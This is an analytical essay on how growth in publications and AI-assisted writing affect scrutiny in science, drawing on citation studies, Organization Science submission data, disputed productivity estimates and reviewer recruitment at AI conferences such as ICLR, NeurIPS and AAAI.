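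Half-lives measured in years became shorter in all four fields. When the researchers instead counted how many papers the field published between the two dates, half-lives stayed roughly constant, with a slight rise in medicine and biology. Each new paper displaces about as much attention as before, but new papers arrive faster. For example, if a paper falls below half its peak once its field has published another 100,000 papers, that takes ten years at 10,000 papers a year and five years at 20,000.

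The result depends partly on how half-life is defined. The data end in 2010, so a late revival in citations had 30 years to extend the half-life of a paper that peaked in 1980, but only ten for one that peaked in 2000. This difference alone could make recent half-lives look shorter. When Della Briotta Parolo and colleagues instead used the first year in which citations dropped to half the peak, the half-life in years hardly changed, and the half-life in papers increased. They also acknowledge that whole disciplines are too broad a unit, because a researcher competes for attention mostly with others on the same topic.

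Comparing each paper with its own peak also leaves out how many citations it received in total. Papers can fade faster without researchers abandoning old work. Pan and colleagues found that the share of references going to papers between about six and 50 years old rose by a quarter over the period they studied. If the faster fading is real, though, most of the downstream use that might expose a paper's errors has to happen within fewer years.

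### Famous papers in large fields

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied which papers get attention when a field publishes many papers. They analysed about 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations from 1960 to 2014 across the 241 Web of Science subjects. For each paper, they counted the citations it received each year from new papers in the same subject. They then compared years when a subject published few papers with years when it published many.

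Citations were more concentrated in the years with more papers. Electrical and electronic engineering is their main example.

| Papers published in the year | Share of citations to the top 0.1% of papers | Top 1% | Bottom 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

The ranking of the most-cited papers was also more stable in larger fields. Across all subjects, the correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's rose from 0.25 when a field published 1,000 papers to 0.74 when it published 100,000. In the largest fields, the most-cited papers on average lost no citations from one year to the next. Papers just outside the top 1% lost about 17%, and those from the fifth percentile down lost nearly a quarter.

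A new paper was less likely ever to become one of the top 0.1% most cited in its field if the field published many others that year. Papers that did get there took a median of nine years in a field with 1,000 papers, but less than a year in a field with 100,000. Chu and Evans take this to mean that a paper in a large field either becomes famous at once or never does, because readers no longer discover it gradually through other people's references.

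They propose two mechanisms. Overloaded readers and reviewers make sense of new work by relating it to papers everyone knows, which pushes authors to cite those papers and avoid ideas that are hard to relate to them. New ideas also compete for attention, and if they arrive too quickly, none has time to spread through the field before others displace it.

These mechanisms are plausible, but the data cannot show that field size is the cause. Fields grow as they get older, and an older field has had more time to settle on its classics. Chu and Evans find an effect of size after adjusting for time, but concede in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that they cannot rule out time as the explanation. The behaviour of veteran researchers does favour size. They cited famous papers more as their field grew, so the change did not come only from newcomers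 with different habits.

Chance may account for some of the difference in rankings. In a field with 1,000 papers a year, the fiftieth most-cited paper may get only a few citations, and two more or fewer can move it many places. In a field a hundred times larger, the top papers get enough citations that their order changes less, even if readers behave the same way.

Chu and Evans also used an index of disruption, which is positive when later papers mostly cite a paper without citing its references, as if it had replaced them. About 49% of papers had a positive score in fields with 1,000 papers a year, but only 13% in fields with 100,000. This is their weakest evidence. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* argues that longer reference lists bias the index. A later paper with 50 references is more likely than one with ten to cite something from the earlier paper's list, which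 lowers the earlier paper's score.

A partial test on another database gave mixed support. *Research Explosion* (He, Sun and Lu, 2023) used 60.8 million papers from 1960 to 2015 to estimate how the size of the literature affects the citations a paper receives in its first five years. After adjusting for the number, age and popularity of each paper's references, it found that in 15 of 20 fields, papers received fewer citations when the literature was larger. The exceptions included biology, chemistry and engineering, which are among the largest fields. The measure of size was the same for every paper published in a given year, so the study cannot separate the effect of growth from other changes over time.

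### Whether citations are becoming more concentrated

In *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*, Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008) used three measures and concluded that citations had become more dispersed, contradicting an earlier study by Evans. In *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023) traced much of the disagreement to uncited papers.

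They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every paper gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 if a single paper gets them all. If one of ten papers has ten citations, four have five each and five have none, the coefficient is 0.57 for all ten and 0.13 for the five cited papers. If each uncited paper then gains one citation, the coefficient for all ten falls to 0.41. But a researcher who leaves out uncited papers would see it rise from 0.13 to 0.41, because the calculation now includes all ten papers instead of five.

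Something similar happened in the real data. The share of papers with no citations after ten years, excluding self-citations, fell from 34% for papers published in 1980 to 11% for those from 2010. When Kozlowski and colleagues included uncited papers, concentration fell by 5% to 8% between 1980 and 2020. When they worked backwards from reference lists and left out uncited papers, it rose by 4% to 7%. The decline in concentration does not depend entirely on uncited papers. The most-cited 10% of each year's papers received 50% of its citations at the start of the period and 44% at the end, though the share of the top 1% stayed near 10%. Most of the decline came between 1990 and about 2005 or 2010. Since then, concentration has been flat or rising, depending on the method.

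Chu and Evans seem to have left out uncited papers, since the bottom half of papers in electrical engineering could not have received 43.7% of the citations if many had none. If so, their inequality figures can rise simply because more papers get a first citation.

Both findings may still be right, because they cover different papers. Kozlowski and colleagues compared papers of similar age over windows of up to ten years. A classic that is still cited decades later drops out of that comparison but stays in Chu and Evans's rankings. Their example is a 1976 paper on measuring quantities of protein, which has been the most-cited article in molecular biology every year since 1982. Attention could have become more even among recent papers while the classics kept a large share of the total.

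Citations can also become more concentrated among authors even as they spread over more papers, because a prominent author may write many of those papers. Kozlowski and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which the most-cited 1% of authors received a growing share of citations. In *Emergence of Structural Disparities in the Web of Scientific Citations*, Nettasinghe and Krishnamurthy (2026) found that citations were increasingly concentrated on authors from elite institutions.

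Citations are spread more unevenly among preprints than among journal articles. *From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite* (2025) compared subject categories on the preprint servers arXiv and bioRxiv with related journals and found greater citation inequality among the preprints in every category. An ignored preprint may have had no outside check, whereas journal articles have usually been reviewed.

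### What reading and citing reveal about checks

These data put an upper limit on how much checking readers can have done, though they don't record the checks themselves. Reviewers in the *BMJ* trial spent just under two hours on a paper and missed most of the major errors, so a reader who spends half an hour, usually looking for something to use, will probably miss more. A large number of readers can make up for this, but one or two are too few.

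The fall in uncited papers is therefore weak evidence that more papers get checked. A paper's first citation may be one entry in a list of 50, and Pan and colleagues attribute the fall to the growing number of references. A good deal of reading also never leads to a citation. In the 2012 survey by Tenopir and colleagues, academics had cited or planned to cite only 43% of the articles they described.

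A highly cited paper has not necessarily been checked successfully. *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (2022) found no relationship in three fields between how often a paper was cited and whether other teams could reproduce it, although it did find one in medicine. Citations may become even less informative as AI systems write more of the literature. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) reports that language models concentrated their citations on certain papers even when researchers chose at random which papers to show them and withheld signs of status and popularity.

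*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) uses a theoretical model that gives one reason why famous work might get more citations without getting more checks. In the model, readers can ignore a paper, trust it or verify it. They estimate the chance ρ that it is right from the author's reputation. Let V be the value of using a correct paper, D the damage from relying on a wrong one, and c the effort of verifying it. Readers ignore a paper if ρ is below c/V, because the effort of verifying it would exceed the expected gain. They trust it if ρ is at least 1 − c/D, because the expected damage is no greater than the effort of verifying it. They verify only papers with ρ between these thresholds.

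If V and D are both 10 and readers give up 1 to verify a paper, they verify papers that have a 10% to 90% chance of being right. If they must give up 4, the range shrinks to 40% to 60%, and at 5 they verify nothing. When papers become easier to write, readers give up more to verify each one because more papers compete for the same attention. They then increasingly believe well-known authors and ignore unknown ones without checking either. AI can also make verification easier, but in the model, once attention is scarce, readers verify a wider range of papers only if the attention needed for a check falls proportionally faster than the effort of writing a paper.

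## Organization Science before and after ChatGPT

The management journal *Organization Science* has published an unusually detailed study of the AI-written text it received and how its editors handled it. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 6,957 initial submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. All four authors edit the journal, so they could study rejected manuscripts as well as published ones. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, which leaves nearly two years of earlier submissions for comparison.

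They ran each abstract through Pangram, a program that scores text from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). In an independent test, Pangram wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,000 human-written samples and missed between 0.45% and 3.8% of AI-written ones. The AI-written samples came entirely from language models, whereas authors often mix AI text with their own. An abstract's score combines Pangram's confidence with the share of the text it attributes to AI, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that AI wrote half the abstract.

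Gartenberg and colleagues scored the full text of 230 manuscripts and found that AI-heavy abstracts usually came with AI-heavy papers. But many manuscripts with low-scoring abstracts also had a good deal of AI text in the body. The lowest band in their results therefore includes manuscripts with AI text, which probably makes the differences between bands look smaller than they are.

### Where the extra submissions came from

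Organization Science received 42% more submissions between January 2024 and November 2025 than between January 2022 and November 2023. Gartenberg and colleagues call the earlier period "before ChatGPT", although more than half of it came after the release. If AI was already adding submissions in 2023, the 42% figure understates the rise. However, splitting the data at the release date gives a smaller increase of 24%, from about 97 submissions a month to 121, calculated from the paper's counts. The average before the release includes some of the pandemic's extra submissions, and the average after it includes 2023, when AI text was still less common.

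After ChatGPT's release, submissions with little or no AI text fell, while every category with more AI text grew. Gartenberg and colleagues conclude that AI accounts for nearly all of the increase in submissions. The shift between categories alone cannot establish that, because authors who would have submitted anyway may have started using AI to write their abstracts.

A comparison of business schools provides better evidence. After the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking schools in 2005 by their output in 24 prestigious journals, some schools published much more in those journals. Gartenberg and colleagues matched 48 of these schools with 48 that had published similar amounts before 2005 but responded less to the ranking. After ChatGPT's release, annual submissions to *Organization Science* rose by about 1.2 more per school in the first group than in the second, and almost all of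 the difference was in manuscripts with AI scores above 15%. Excluding schools in mainland China and Hong Kong reduced the effect by a third. Past publishing is only a rough guide to what a school rewards today, but the result suggests that AI increases submissions most where researchers have strong reasons to submit more.

The growth in submissions to *Organization Science* is also unlikely to come only from the journal's reputation, since submissions rose across journals that use ScholarOne. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Bhargava, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions to *Management Science* rose 22%, from 4,710 in 2024 to 5,735 in 2025.

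Much of the increase in submissions never reached reviewers. The counts in *More Versus Better* imply that editors sent at most about 10% more manuscripts a month to review after ChatGPT's release than before. The share of submissions that reached reviewers fell from at least 59% to 52%.

### Which manuscripts the editors rejected

The table shows outcomes for manuscripts submitted after ChatGPT's release. Readability is measured in standard deviations from the average, and an invitation to revise is the usual step before acceptance.

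| AI score of abstract | Manuscripts | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% | 0.04 |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% | −0.33 |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% | −0.61 |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% | −1.27 |

Light use of AI was not associated with worse outcomes, but editors desk-rejected a much higher share of manuscripts that scored above 30% for AI use. Gartenberg and colleagues report a gap of nearly 30 percentage points in desk rejections at that threshold. By their counts, however, the rates were 62% above it and 43% below, a gap of 19 points. Only the heaviest AI users show a gap close to 30 points.

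The prose also became harder to read. Gartenberg and colleagues measured it mainly with Flesch Reading Ease, a formula based on sentence length and syllables per word. The average score was 1.28 standard deviations lower in January 2026 than in January 2021. AI text used more jargon and abstract nouns, but it used less passive voice and hedged less. Nearly everyone who reviewed the paper questioned whether such formulas measure writing quality, which is reasonable, since a short sentence can still be vague.

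Weaker prose explains little of the difference in rejection rates. A one-standard-deviation improvement in readability was associated with a desk-rejection rate about 2.3 percentage points lower. The readability gap between the heaviest and lightest users of AI would therefore account for about three of the 26 percentage points between their rejection rates.

The mix of authors explains more of the link between AI scores and desk rejection. Editors desk-rejected teams based entirely in non-English-speaking countries about 32 percentage points more often than other teams. Moving from an AI score of 0 to 1 was associated with a desk-rejection rate 27 points higher before adjusting for this difference, and 19 points higher after. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared manuscripts by the same author, the AI score no longer had a significant association with rejection. AI text may therefore mostly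 indicate which authors submit weaker manuscripts, rather than make good manuscripts worse. However, authors who submitted only once contribute nothing to that comparison, so it could miss a moderate effect.

Rejection also doesn't reliably show that research is bad, because editors may have recognised a chatbot's style and held it against the authors. Gartenberg and colleagues think this is unlikely given the period, but the data run to 2026, and by then many readers knew what such text looks like. Editors at a management journal also reject sound papers because the theoretical contribution is too small.

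### Reviews written with AI

More than 30% of the journal's recent reviews contain some AI text. To isolate what AI changes, Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same manuscript and adjusted for each reviewer's usual habits. Fully AI-written reviews were not longer than others, but they were 2.4 standard deviations less readable. They used more words about theory and fewer about data, each by about a quarter of a standard deviation. They also covered a narrower range of topics, though this result comes from only 118 heavily AI-written reviews.

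The shift away from data could make reviews a weaker check, because a request for more theory usually cannot expose an error the way a question about how the authors chose their sample can. But counting words like "sample" and "experiment" does not show how many errors reviewers caught, and the analysis leaves out the 21% of reviews submitted as PDFs.

AI-written reviews had no detectable effect on whether editors rejected a manuscript. Gartenberg and colleagues think editors probably disregarded these reviews and relied on their own judgment or on the other reviewers. If so, a manuscript with three reviews on record, one of them written by AI, may have received only two useful ones.

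The journal coped with the growth by expanding from six deputy editors to 11 and from about 30 active senior editors to 60, which kept the average workload level or reduced it. Some deputy editors still handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. Nearly all the articles published so far have low AI scores, so the screening seems to have worked, though it required many more volunteers. Not every journal can double its number of editors, especially if all of them recruit from the same field. Lamar Pierce, the editor-in-chief, argues in WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals* (2026) that journals should design a new system from scratch instead of adjusting the present one.

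### When polish and effort become cheap

Editors cannot study every submission closely, so they rely partly on signs of care, such as polished prose. The work needed to complete a manuscript also helps them, because it discourages people from writing up weak ideas. AI reduces the effort needed both to polish prose and to complete a manuscript.

Suppose a journal receives 40 strong manuscripts and 60 weak ones, and the editor sends every polished manuscript to reviewers, who have 440 hours in total. At first, 80% of the strong manuscripts are polished but only 20% of the weak ones. Then AI makes polishing easier, so 80% of the weak manuscripts are polished too. Finally, because writing takes less effort, the number of weak submissions doubles.

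| Situation | Strong papers reviewed | Weak papers reviewed | Hours per paper | Share of hours on weak papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish and effort costly | 32 | 12 | 10 | 27% |
| Polish cheap | 32 | 48 | 5.5 | 60% |
| Polish and effort cheap | 32 | 96 | 3.4 | 75% |

The strong papers have not changed, but each gets about a third of the attention it used to. Achim formally models the same loss of signals in peer review, and Bergstrom and Gross describe how hurried reviewing could then attract even more weak submissions.

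As submissions rise, reviewers can keep spending the same time on each paper only if authors wait longer for a response. Bhargava and colleagues model the expected response time as 1/(μ − λ), where μ is the number of manuscripts reviewers can handle in a month and λ is the number that arrive. If reviewers can handle 100, an increase from 80 arrivals to 95 makes the wait four times as long. The journal can shorten the wait by giving each manuscript less time, but its judgments then become less accurate.

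Editors at *Organization Science* rejected many AI-heavy manuscripts, so they evidently looked beyond polish. Still, 454 AI-heavy manuscripts (those with scores above 30%) reached reviewers, making up 18% of all manuscripts reviewed. Excluding manuscripts apparently still awaiting a decision, 15% of the AI-heavy ones received an invitation to revise, compared with 23% of those with lower scores. Reviewers therefore handled about 6.5 AI-heavy manuscripts for each invitation, compared with 4.3 for the others.

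Broader evidence suggests that prose has become a worse signal. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined whether preprints posted from 2023 onward had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Preprints with more complex prose were more likely to have been accepted if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a 2024 machine-learning conference followed the same pattern.

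The measure of complexity was Flesch Reading Ease with its sign reversed, so the text that Gartenberg and colleagues call worse writing is what Kusumegi and colleagues treat as a traditional sign of merit. Both found that AI text scores as more complex, but they differ on what complexity used to indicate, and neither measured whether an editor would call the prose polished. Another possible explanation for the reversal is that very complex prose in AI-assisted papers may indicate that the authors left more of the writing, and perhaps more of the thinking, to the model.

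### How much more each researcher produces

Kusumegi and colleagues also estimated how much AI raises individual output, using 2.1 million preprints posted to arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN between January 2018 and June 2024. Their detector compared the words in each abstract with those typical of human and AI writing. They treated an author as an AI adopter from the month of the first flagged abstract, then compared the author's output before and after that month with that of similar authors with no flagged abstracts.

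Adopters' output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN. The estimates ranged from 24% for arXiv researchers with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries to 89% for bioRxiv researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions. Names and institutions only roughly indicate who is a native English speaker.

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, object that this way of dating adoption would show a gain even if AI had no effect. Suppose an author posts two papers in half of all months and none in the rest, and a detector flags 20% of papers at random. A month with no papers is never flagged, and a month with two escapes a flag 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so unflagged months average only 0.78 papers. The month before the first flag is always unflagged, while the months after it can be of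 either kind and average one paper. Output therefore seems to rise by 28% although the author's publishing rate has not changed.

The bias grows with p, the share of papers flagged. If monthly output follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent random events, the false gain is 1/(1 − p) − 1, or 25% when p is 20%.

Renault and colleagues then rebuilt the arXiv analysis. Their version of the AI detector gave a gain of about 43%. Flagging abstracts that contained one of the ordinary words "data", "paper" or "find" gave a gain of about 45% on average. Flagging 10%, 20% and 30% of papers at random gave gains of 17%, 36% and 55%. Running the detector on papers from before ChatGPT still gave a gain of 12%.

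In their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept that the bias exists but argue that it does not explain the whole gain. They point out that random flags can also pick up a real effect, because authors who became more productive with AI have more papers to flag. When they randomly flagged 14.7% of papers, the same share that their detector flagged, the detector's estimate was still about 13% higher.

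They also tried methods that avoid the problem. Authors flagged for AI text in 2023 posted 17% more papers in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022, or 25% more under a stricter definition. This comparison has no control group, so it includes any general rise in output. Comparing them with both non-adopters and future adopters gave an increase of about 7%, which is probably too low because the future adopters later benefit from AI as well. The same tests found no gain before ChatGPT. A positive association seems likely, but these estimates are well below the original 36% for arXiv. None proves that AI caused the increase, since researchers may adopt it when they already have more to write up. The estimates also reflect the models of 2023 and early 2024, which were much weaker than today's.

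### Sound work that AI helps researchers publish

The number of papers can grow without their quality falling. A researcher with good results but poor English can spend weeks on a draft, and a language model can remove much of that work. Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025), in *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*, studied peer-reviewed articles. They followed 107,418 researchers in economics, psychology and other social sciences from 2019 to 2025, half of whom had begun using more of the words typical of AI writing. They matched each researcher in that half with one who had a similar record before ChatGPT.

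By 2025, the AI-assisted writers were publishing 72% more than the comparison group. The gain was 97% in countries whose languages are distant from English and 57% in English-speaking ones. The average prestige of the journals they published in rose by about 1%, and the number of their articles in the top 5% of journals rose by 81%. So at least some of the additional articles went to demanding journals, although prestige does not guarantee that a finding is correct.

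The size of the gain is doubtful for a reason similar to the one Renault and colleagues raise. An author who publishes more after 2022 has more chances to use a telltale word, and so is more likely to count as AI-assisted. If each article has a 20% chance of containing one, an author with five articles has a 67% chance of using one at least once. Using only single-authored papers to identify AI-assisted writers reduced the 2025 gain to 52% and left no significant improvement in journal prestige, but it did not remove this problem.

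Researchers outside English-speaking countries seem to use AI more. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) estimates that after ChatGPT's release, the share of AI-written sentences in papers rose by 6.6 percentage points for first authors outside English-speaking countries and by 4.6 points for those within them. At *Organization Science*, AI text did not help teams from non-English-speaking countries past the initial screening. Among manuscripts that reached reviewers, AI text was associated with more rejections only for the other teams. Better English may have helped some good papers at that stage, though Gartenberg and colleagues conclude only that AI did not hurt teams from non-English-speaking countries a second time.

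## AI conferences: reviewers recruited as fast as submissions arrive

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, where everyone submits by the same deadline and reviewers have a few weeks to read. Authors then answer the reviews in a rebuttal, and an area chair, a senior researcher in charge of a batch of papers, recommends which to accept. AI conferences send most submissions to reviewers, while the journal *Organization Science* sends only about half. When submissions to a conference double, its organisers therefore need about twice as many reviews by the same date.

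Submissions to AI conferences have grown much faster than submissions to journals. NeurIPS received 9,467 in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025 (NeurIPS, *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, 2025), an increase of about 18% a year. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) received about 11,600 in 2025 and 19,525 in 2026. Submissions to the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) roughly doubled in one year. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the 2026 conference, AAAI-26, received nearly 29,000 submissions from 75,000 authors.

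NeurIPS has probably grown again since. In *NeurIPS 2026*, Sokolov and Kogan (2026) count 7,896 papers in the 2026 main track, up from 5,290 in 2025. If the conference again accepted about 24.5% of submissions, it received about 32,000.

### Whether reviews per paper fell

The organisers recruited reviewers on a similar scale. In the table, AAAI's figures cover its whole programme committee, including senior members and area chairs. ICLR's reviewer counts come from its fact sheets, which IMC's *Reflections on ICLR 2026* cites.

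| Conference | Submissions | Reviewers | Reviewers per submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI-25 | about 15,000 | just under 10,000 | about 0.65 |
| AAAI-26 | about 29,000 | over 28,000 | about 0.97 |
| ICLR 2025 | about 11,600 | 18,325 | 1.58 |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 21,674 | 1.11 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 20,518 | 0.95 |

AAAI recruited reviewers faster than its submissions grew. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026*, describe assigning three reviewers to each paper in the first of two phases. Some of those reviewers apparently didn't submit reviews, since Jenkins and Taylor (2026), in *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference*, report only that each of nearly 26,000 papers got at least two human reviews, and that papers reaching the second phase got at least three. The minimum was also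 two in earlier years. For AAAI-27, AAAI (2026) plans three reviewers per paper in the first phase and up to five reviews in all.

At ICLR the number of reviewers rose by 18% and submissions by 68%. Papers still got plenty of reviews: the 76,139 that ICLR (2026) reports come to 3.9 per submission. If papers averaged the same in 2025, each reviewer wrote about 2.5 reviews that year and 3.5 in 2026. (ICLR's own account gives 18,054 reviewers for 2026, perhaps because some of those on the fact sheet never wrote a review. On that count, the load was 4.2.)

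These figures don't show a fall in reviews per paper, and every paper that enters review still has at least two readers who could object to it. But scrutiny also depends on how long those readers spend on the paper, how much they know about the subject and whether they judge independently. If ICLR reviewers had no more hours to give in 2026 than in 2025, the time spent on each review fell by about 30%.

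Resubmission makes the figures harder to interpret. These conferences reject about three-quarters of submissions, and many rejected papers go to the next conference a few months later. If a paper has a one-in-four chance each time and is resubmitted until accepted, it needs four attempts on average and receives about 16 reviews. Some of the growth in submissions may therefore be the same papers returning. A resubmitted paper also gets more scrutiny than the figure for a single conference suggests, though much of the extra reviewing repeats earlier work, as it does at journals.

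### Authors required to review

Conferences have kept up largely by making reviewing a condition of submitting, an arrangement called reciprocal reviewing. At AAAI-26, one of each paper's three assigned reviewers was reciprocal. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, adopted a requirement for 2026, and for 2027 ICLR ties the amount of reviewing authors must do to the number of papers they submit.

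Requiring people to review gets more reports written, but it cannot make reviewers careful. In *Responsible Reviewing Initiative for NeurIPS 2025*, Koniusz, Chen and colleagues complain of late and low-quality reviews. The conference introduced penalties that year. Organisers could withhold the reviews of an author's paper until the author had finished reviewing for others. They also rejected 11 papers because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer. The conference had more than 20,000 reviewers, so the 11 cases probably reflect how bad a review had to be to incur this penalty more than how many reviews were poor.

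Organisers also accepted less experienced people. NeurIPS filled more of its area-chair positions from self-nominations in 2025, so more area chairs were new to the job. Its organisers warn that reviewers may lack the background for subjects new to the field, and that even experienced reviewers struggle in areas where a community of experts is still forming. AAAI told its 2026 reviewers that some papers would be adjacent to their field instead of a perfect match.

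It is hard to tell how far assignments drifted from reviewers' expertise. AAAI-26 used software to compare each paper with a reviewer's past work and give it a content score between 0 and 1. The software then raised that score to a power set by the reviewer's bid, which was 0.25 for a reviewer eager to read the paper and 20 for an unwilling one. A score of 0.5 therefore became 0.84 with an eager bid and almost zero with an unwilling one. More than half of the 16,010 reviewers who bid positively on at least one paper received only papers they had bid on, which is reassuring. But the other 8,844 reviewers, 36% of the pool, made no positive bid.

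Cui and colleagues report that their assignment achieved 97.2% of the highest possible total match score. Giving up the other 2.8% allowed it to eliminate cases in which two reviewers bid on, and received, each other's papers. The older method would have created 950 such pairs, who could have traded favourable reviews. But the highest possible score was itself limited by the reviewers AAAI had. If a subject has too few experts, any algorithm will send some of its papers to people who don't know it well.

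### More authors or more papers per author

Compulsory reviewing can keep pace only if the number of authors grows along with the number of papers. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, tested this for computer science, using arXiv preprints, ICLR submissions and an index of formal publications. They divided the credit for each paper equally, so each of four co-authors gets a quarter of a paper. The number of papers P then equals the number of authors A multiplied by the average output per author Q. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and each part has a share of the growth:

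log growth in P = log growth in A + log growth in Q

At ICLR, submissions grew 23.9-fold between 2017 and 2025, while the number of distinct authors grew 25-fold. On a log scale, author growth accounts for about 101% of the increase (ln 25 ÷ ln 23.9), which exceeds 100% because output per author fell slightly. For computer-science preprints on arXiv between 2022 and 2025, the period after ChatGPT's release, the share was 98.9%, or 91.1% when Li and colleagues credited each paper only to its first author.

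The average number of reviews each author must write doesn't depend on the size of the field, which is encouraging for peer review. If each paper needs r reviews and there are Q papers per author, the average author must write r × Q reviews. Computer-science preprint authors averaged about half a paper each in 2025, so four reviews per paper would require two reviews a year from each author, whether the field had 10,000 authors or 300,000. Li and colleagues therefore consider reciprocal reviewing potentially sustainable, provided that conferences train newcomers and match papers to expertise. On this view, AAAI-26 could have recruited more reviewers, since its committee was only about 37% as large as its pool of authors.

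The weakness of recruiting authors as reviewers is that many are not ready to review. Of roughly 309,000 people who posted a computer-science preprint in 2025, about two-thirds had posted their first after 2021. If only the other third reviewed, giving each of the year's roughly 152,000 preprints four reviews would take 5.8 reviews per person, compared with two if everyone reviewed. This overstates the load, because someone who arrived in 2022 has had time to learn, and about three-quarters of entrants between 2010 and 2024 had already published somewhere. But some had published only in medicine or engineering, and the number of entrants with no computer-science record was growing about three times as fast as the number with one.

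Longer author lists also inflate the number of authors. The average computer-science preprint had 2.6 authors in 2010–2012 and 4.8 in 2023–2025. In 2025, about 90% of the authors credited with less than a quarter of a paper had one paper with at least five names on it. Some of them may have contributed a dataset or a single experiment and would struggle to judge a whole paper. The first-author figure of 91.1% largely avoids this problem, and by that measure most of the growth still comes from new people.

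People who posted preprints in both 2021 and 2025 increased their output by 41%, from 0.70 to 0.99 papers a year. Average output stayed stable because many low-output newcomers arrived, so it doesn't rule out an effect of AI on productivity. The 41% increase doesn't measure that effect, though, because the comparison leaves out everyone who had stopped posting by 2025, and a doctoral student in 2021 may have been running a research group four years later.

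### Papers that bring no reviewer

Li and colleagues' data end in 2025, and there are signs that the pattern has since changed. ICLR reports that about 20% of submissions to its 2026 conference had no author on the reviewing committee. Its organisers expect a much higher share in 2027, and other conferences have told them that much of the latest growth comes from papers with no author qualified to review.

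These papers were weaker on average. ICLR says it desk-rejected a quarter of them, but that would be more than the 779 desk rejections in its published total, so the two figures are probably based on different counts. It accepted the rest, roughly 2,900 papers, at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee. At 3.9 reviews each, those 2,900 would have required more than 11,000 reviews from other papers' authors. About 40% of the papers without a reviewer came from authors who had submitted several such papers.

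For 2027, ICLR limits each author to 20 papers, only one of which may have no author who qualifies as a reviewer. It will reject excess papers at random. The limit of 20 will have little direct effect, since fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it in 2026. The one-paper limit addresses the mismatch between papers and reviewers more directly, but it gives newcomers a reason to add an established researcher who did none of the work. The paper would then appear to bring a qualified reviewer without adding anyone to the pool. Organisers also concede that the rule may restrict experienced researchers from other fields whose publication venues are not on the conference's list.

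In *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, Su and Su say that the pool of high-quality reviewers has grown much more slowly than submissions. This is compatible with the counts in the table, because a conference can triple its committee in a year, but reviewers take much longer to gain experience.

### Whether committees agree

NeurIPS has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees to see how often they would disagree. The committees disagreed on 26% of 166 papers in 2014 and on 23% of 882 papers in 2021, although the conference had grown more than fivefold in between. If rapid recruitment had made reviewing less reliable, the disagreement rate should have risen.

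Growth up to 2021 had therefore not made decisions noticeably more arbitrary, but they were already quite arbitrary. If each committee accepts 23 of 100 papers and the two disagree on 23, each rejects 11 or 12 of the papers the other accepts, or about half. Two committees that each accepted 23 papers at random would disagree on about 35, so reviewing was modestly better than chance.

Both experiments predate the recent surge in submissions and the spread of AI tools. They also measured agreement about merit, which includes whether a result is interesting. If both committees accept a paper with a false theorem because neither noticed the mistake, that counts as agreement.

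Newer evidence on consistency is weaker. The organisers of NeurIPS 2025 describe large-scale recruitment as a source of noise. They also noticed reviewers raising their scores just to end an argument with authors, then staying silent or critical in private discussion. ICLR found that its 2026 decisions followed reviewers' opinions much as they had in earlier years, but this compares scores with decisions within one committee, so it does not show whether different reviewers would have given the same scores.

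ICLR 2026 also lost part of its review process when somebody exploited a flaw in the reviewing website during the discussion period and released the names of authors and reviewers for many submissions. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. The organisers froze the discussions, reset every score to its pre-rebuttal value and asked new area chairs to infer how each discussion would have ended. Submissions still averaged 3.9 reviews, but reviewers lost much of their opportunity to test the authors' answers.

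### Reviews written by AI

Some of those reviews also involved little human effort. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), Pangram, whose detector was used at *Organization Science*, judged 21% of the ICLR 2026 reviews to be fully AI-generated and found signs of AI in more than half. A similar test on reviews from 2022 labelled nearly all of them fully human-written.

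Excluding fully AI-generated reviews lowers the average number of reviews per submission from 3.9 to about 3.1. If these reviews were spread at random among papers with four reviews each, 61% of papers would have at least one, and about 20% would have two or more.

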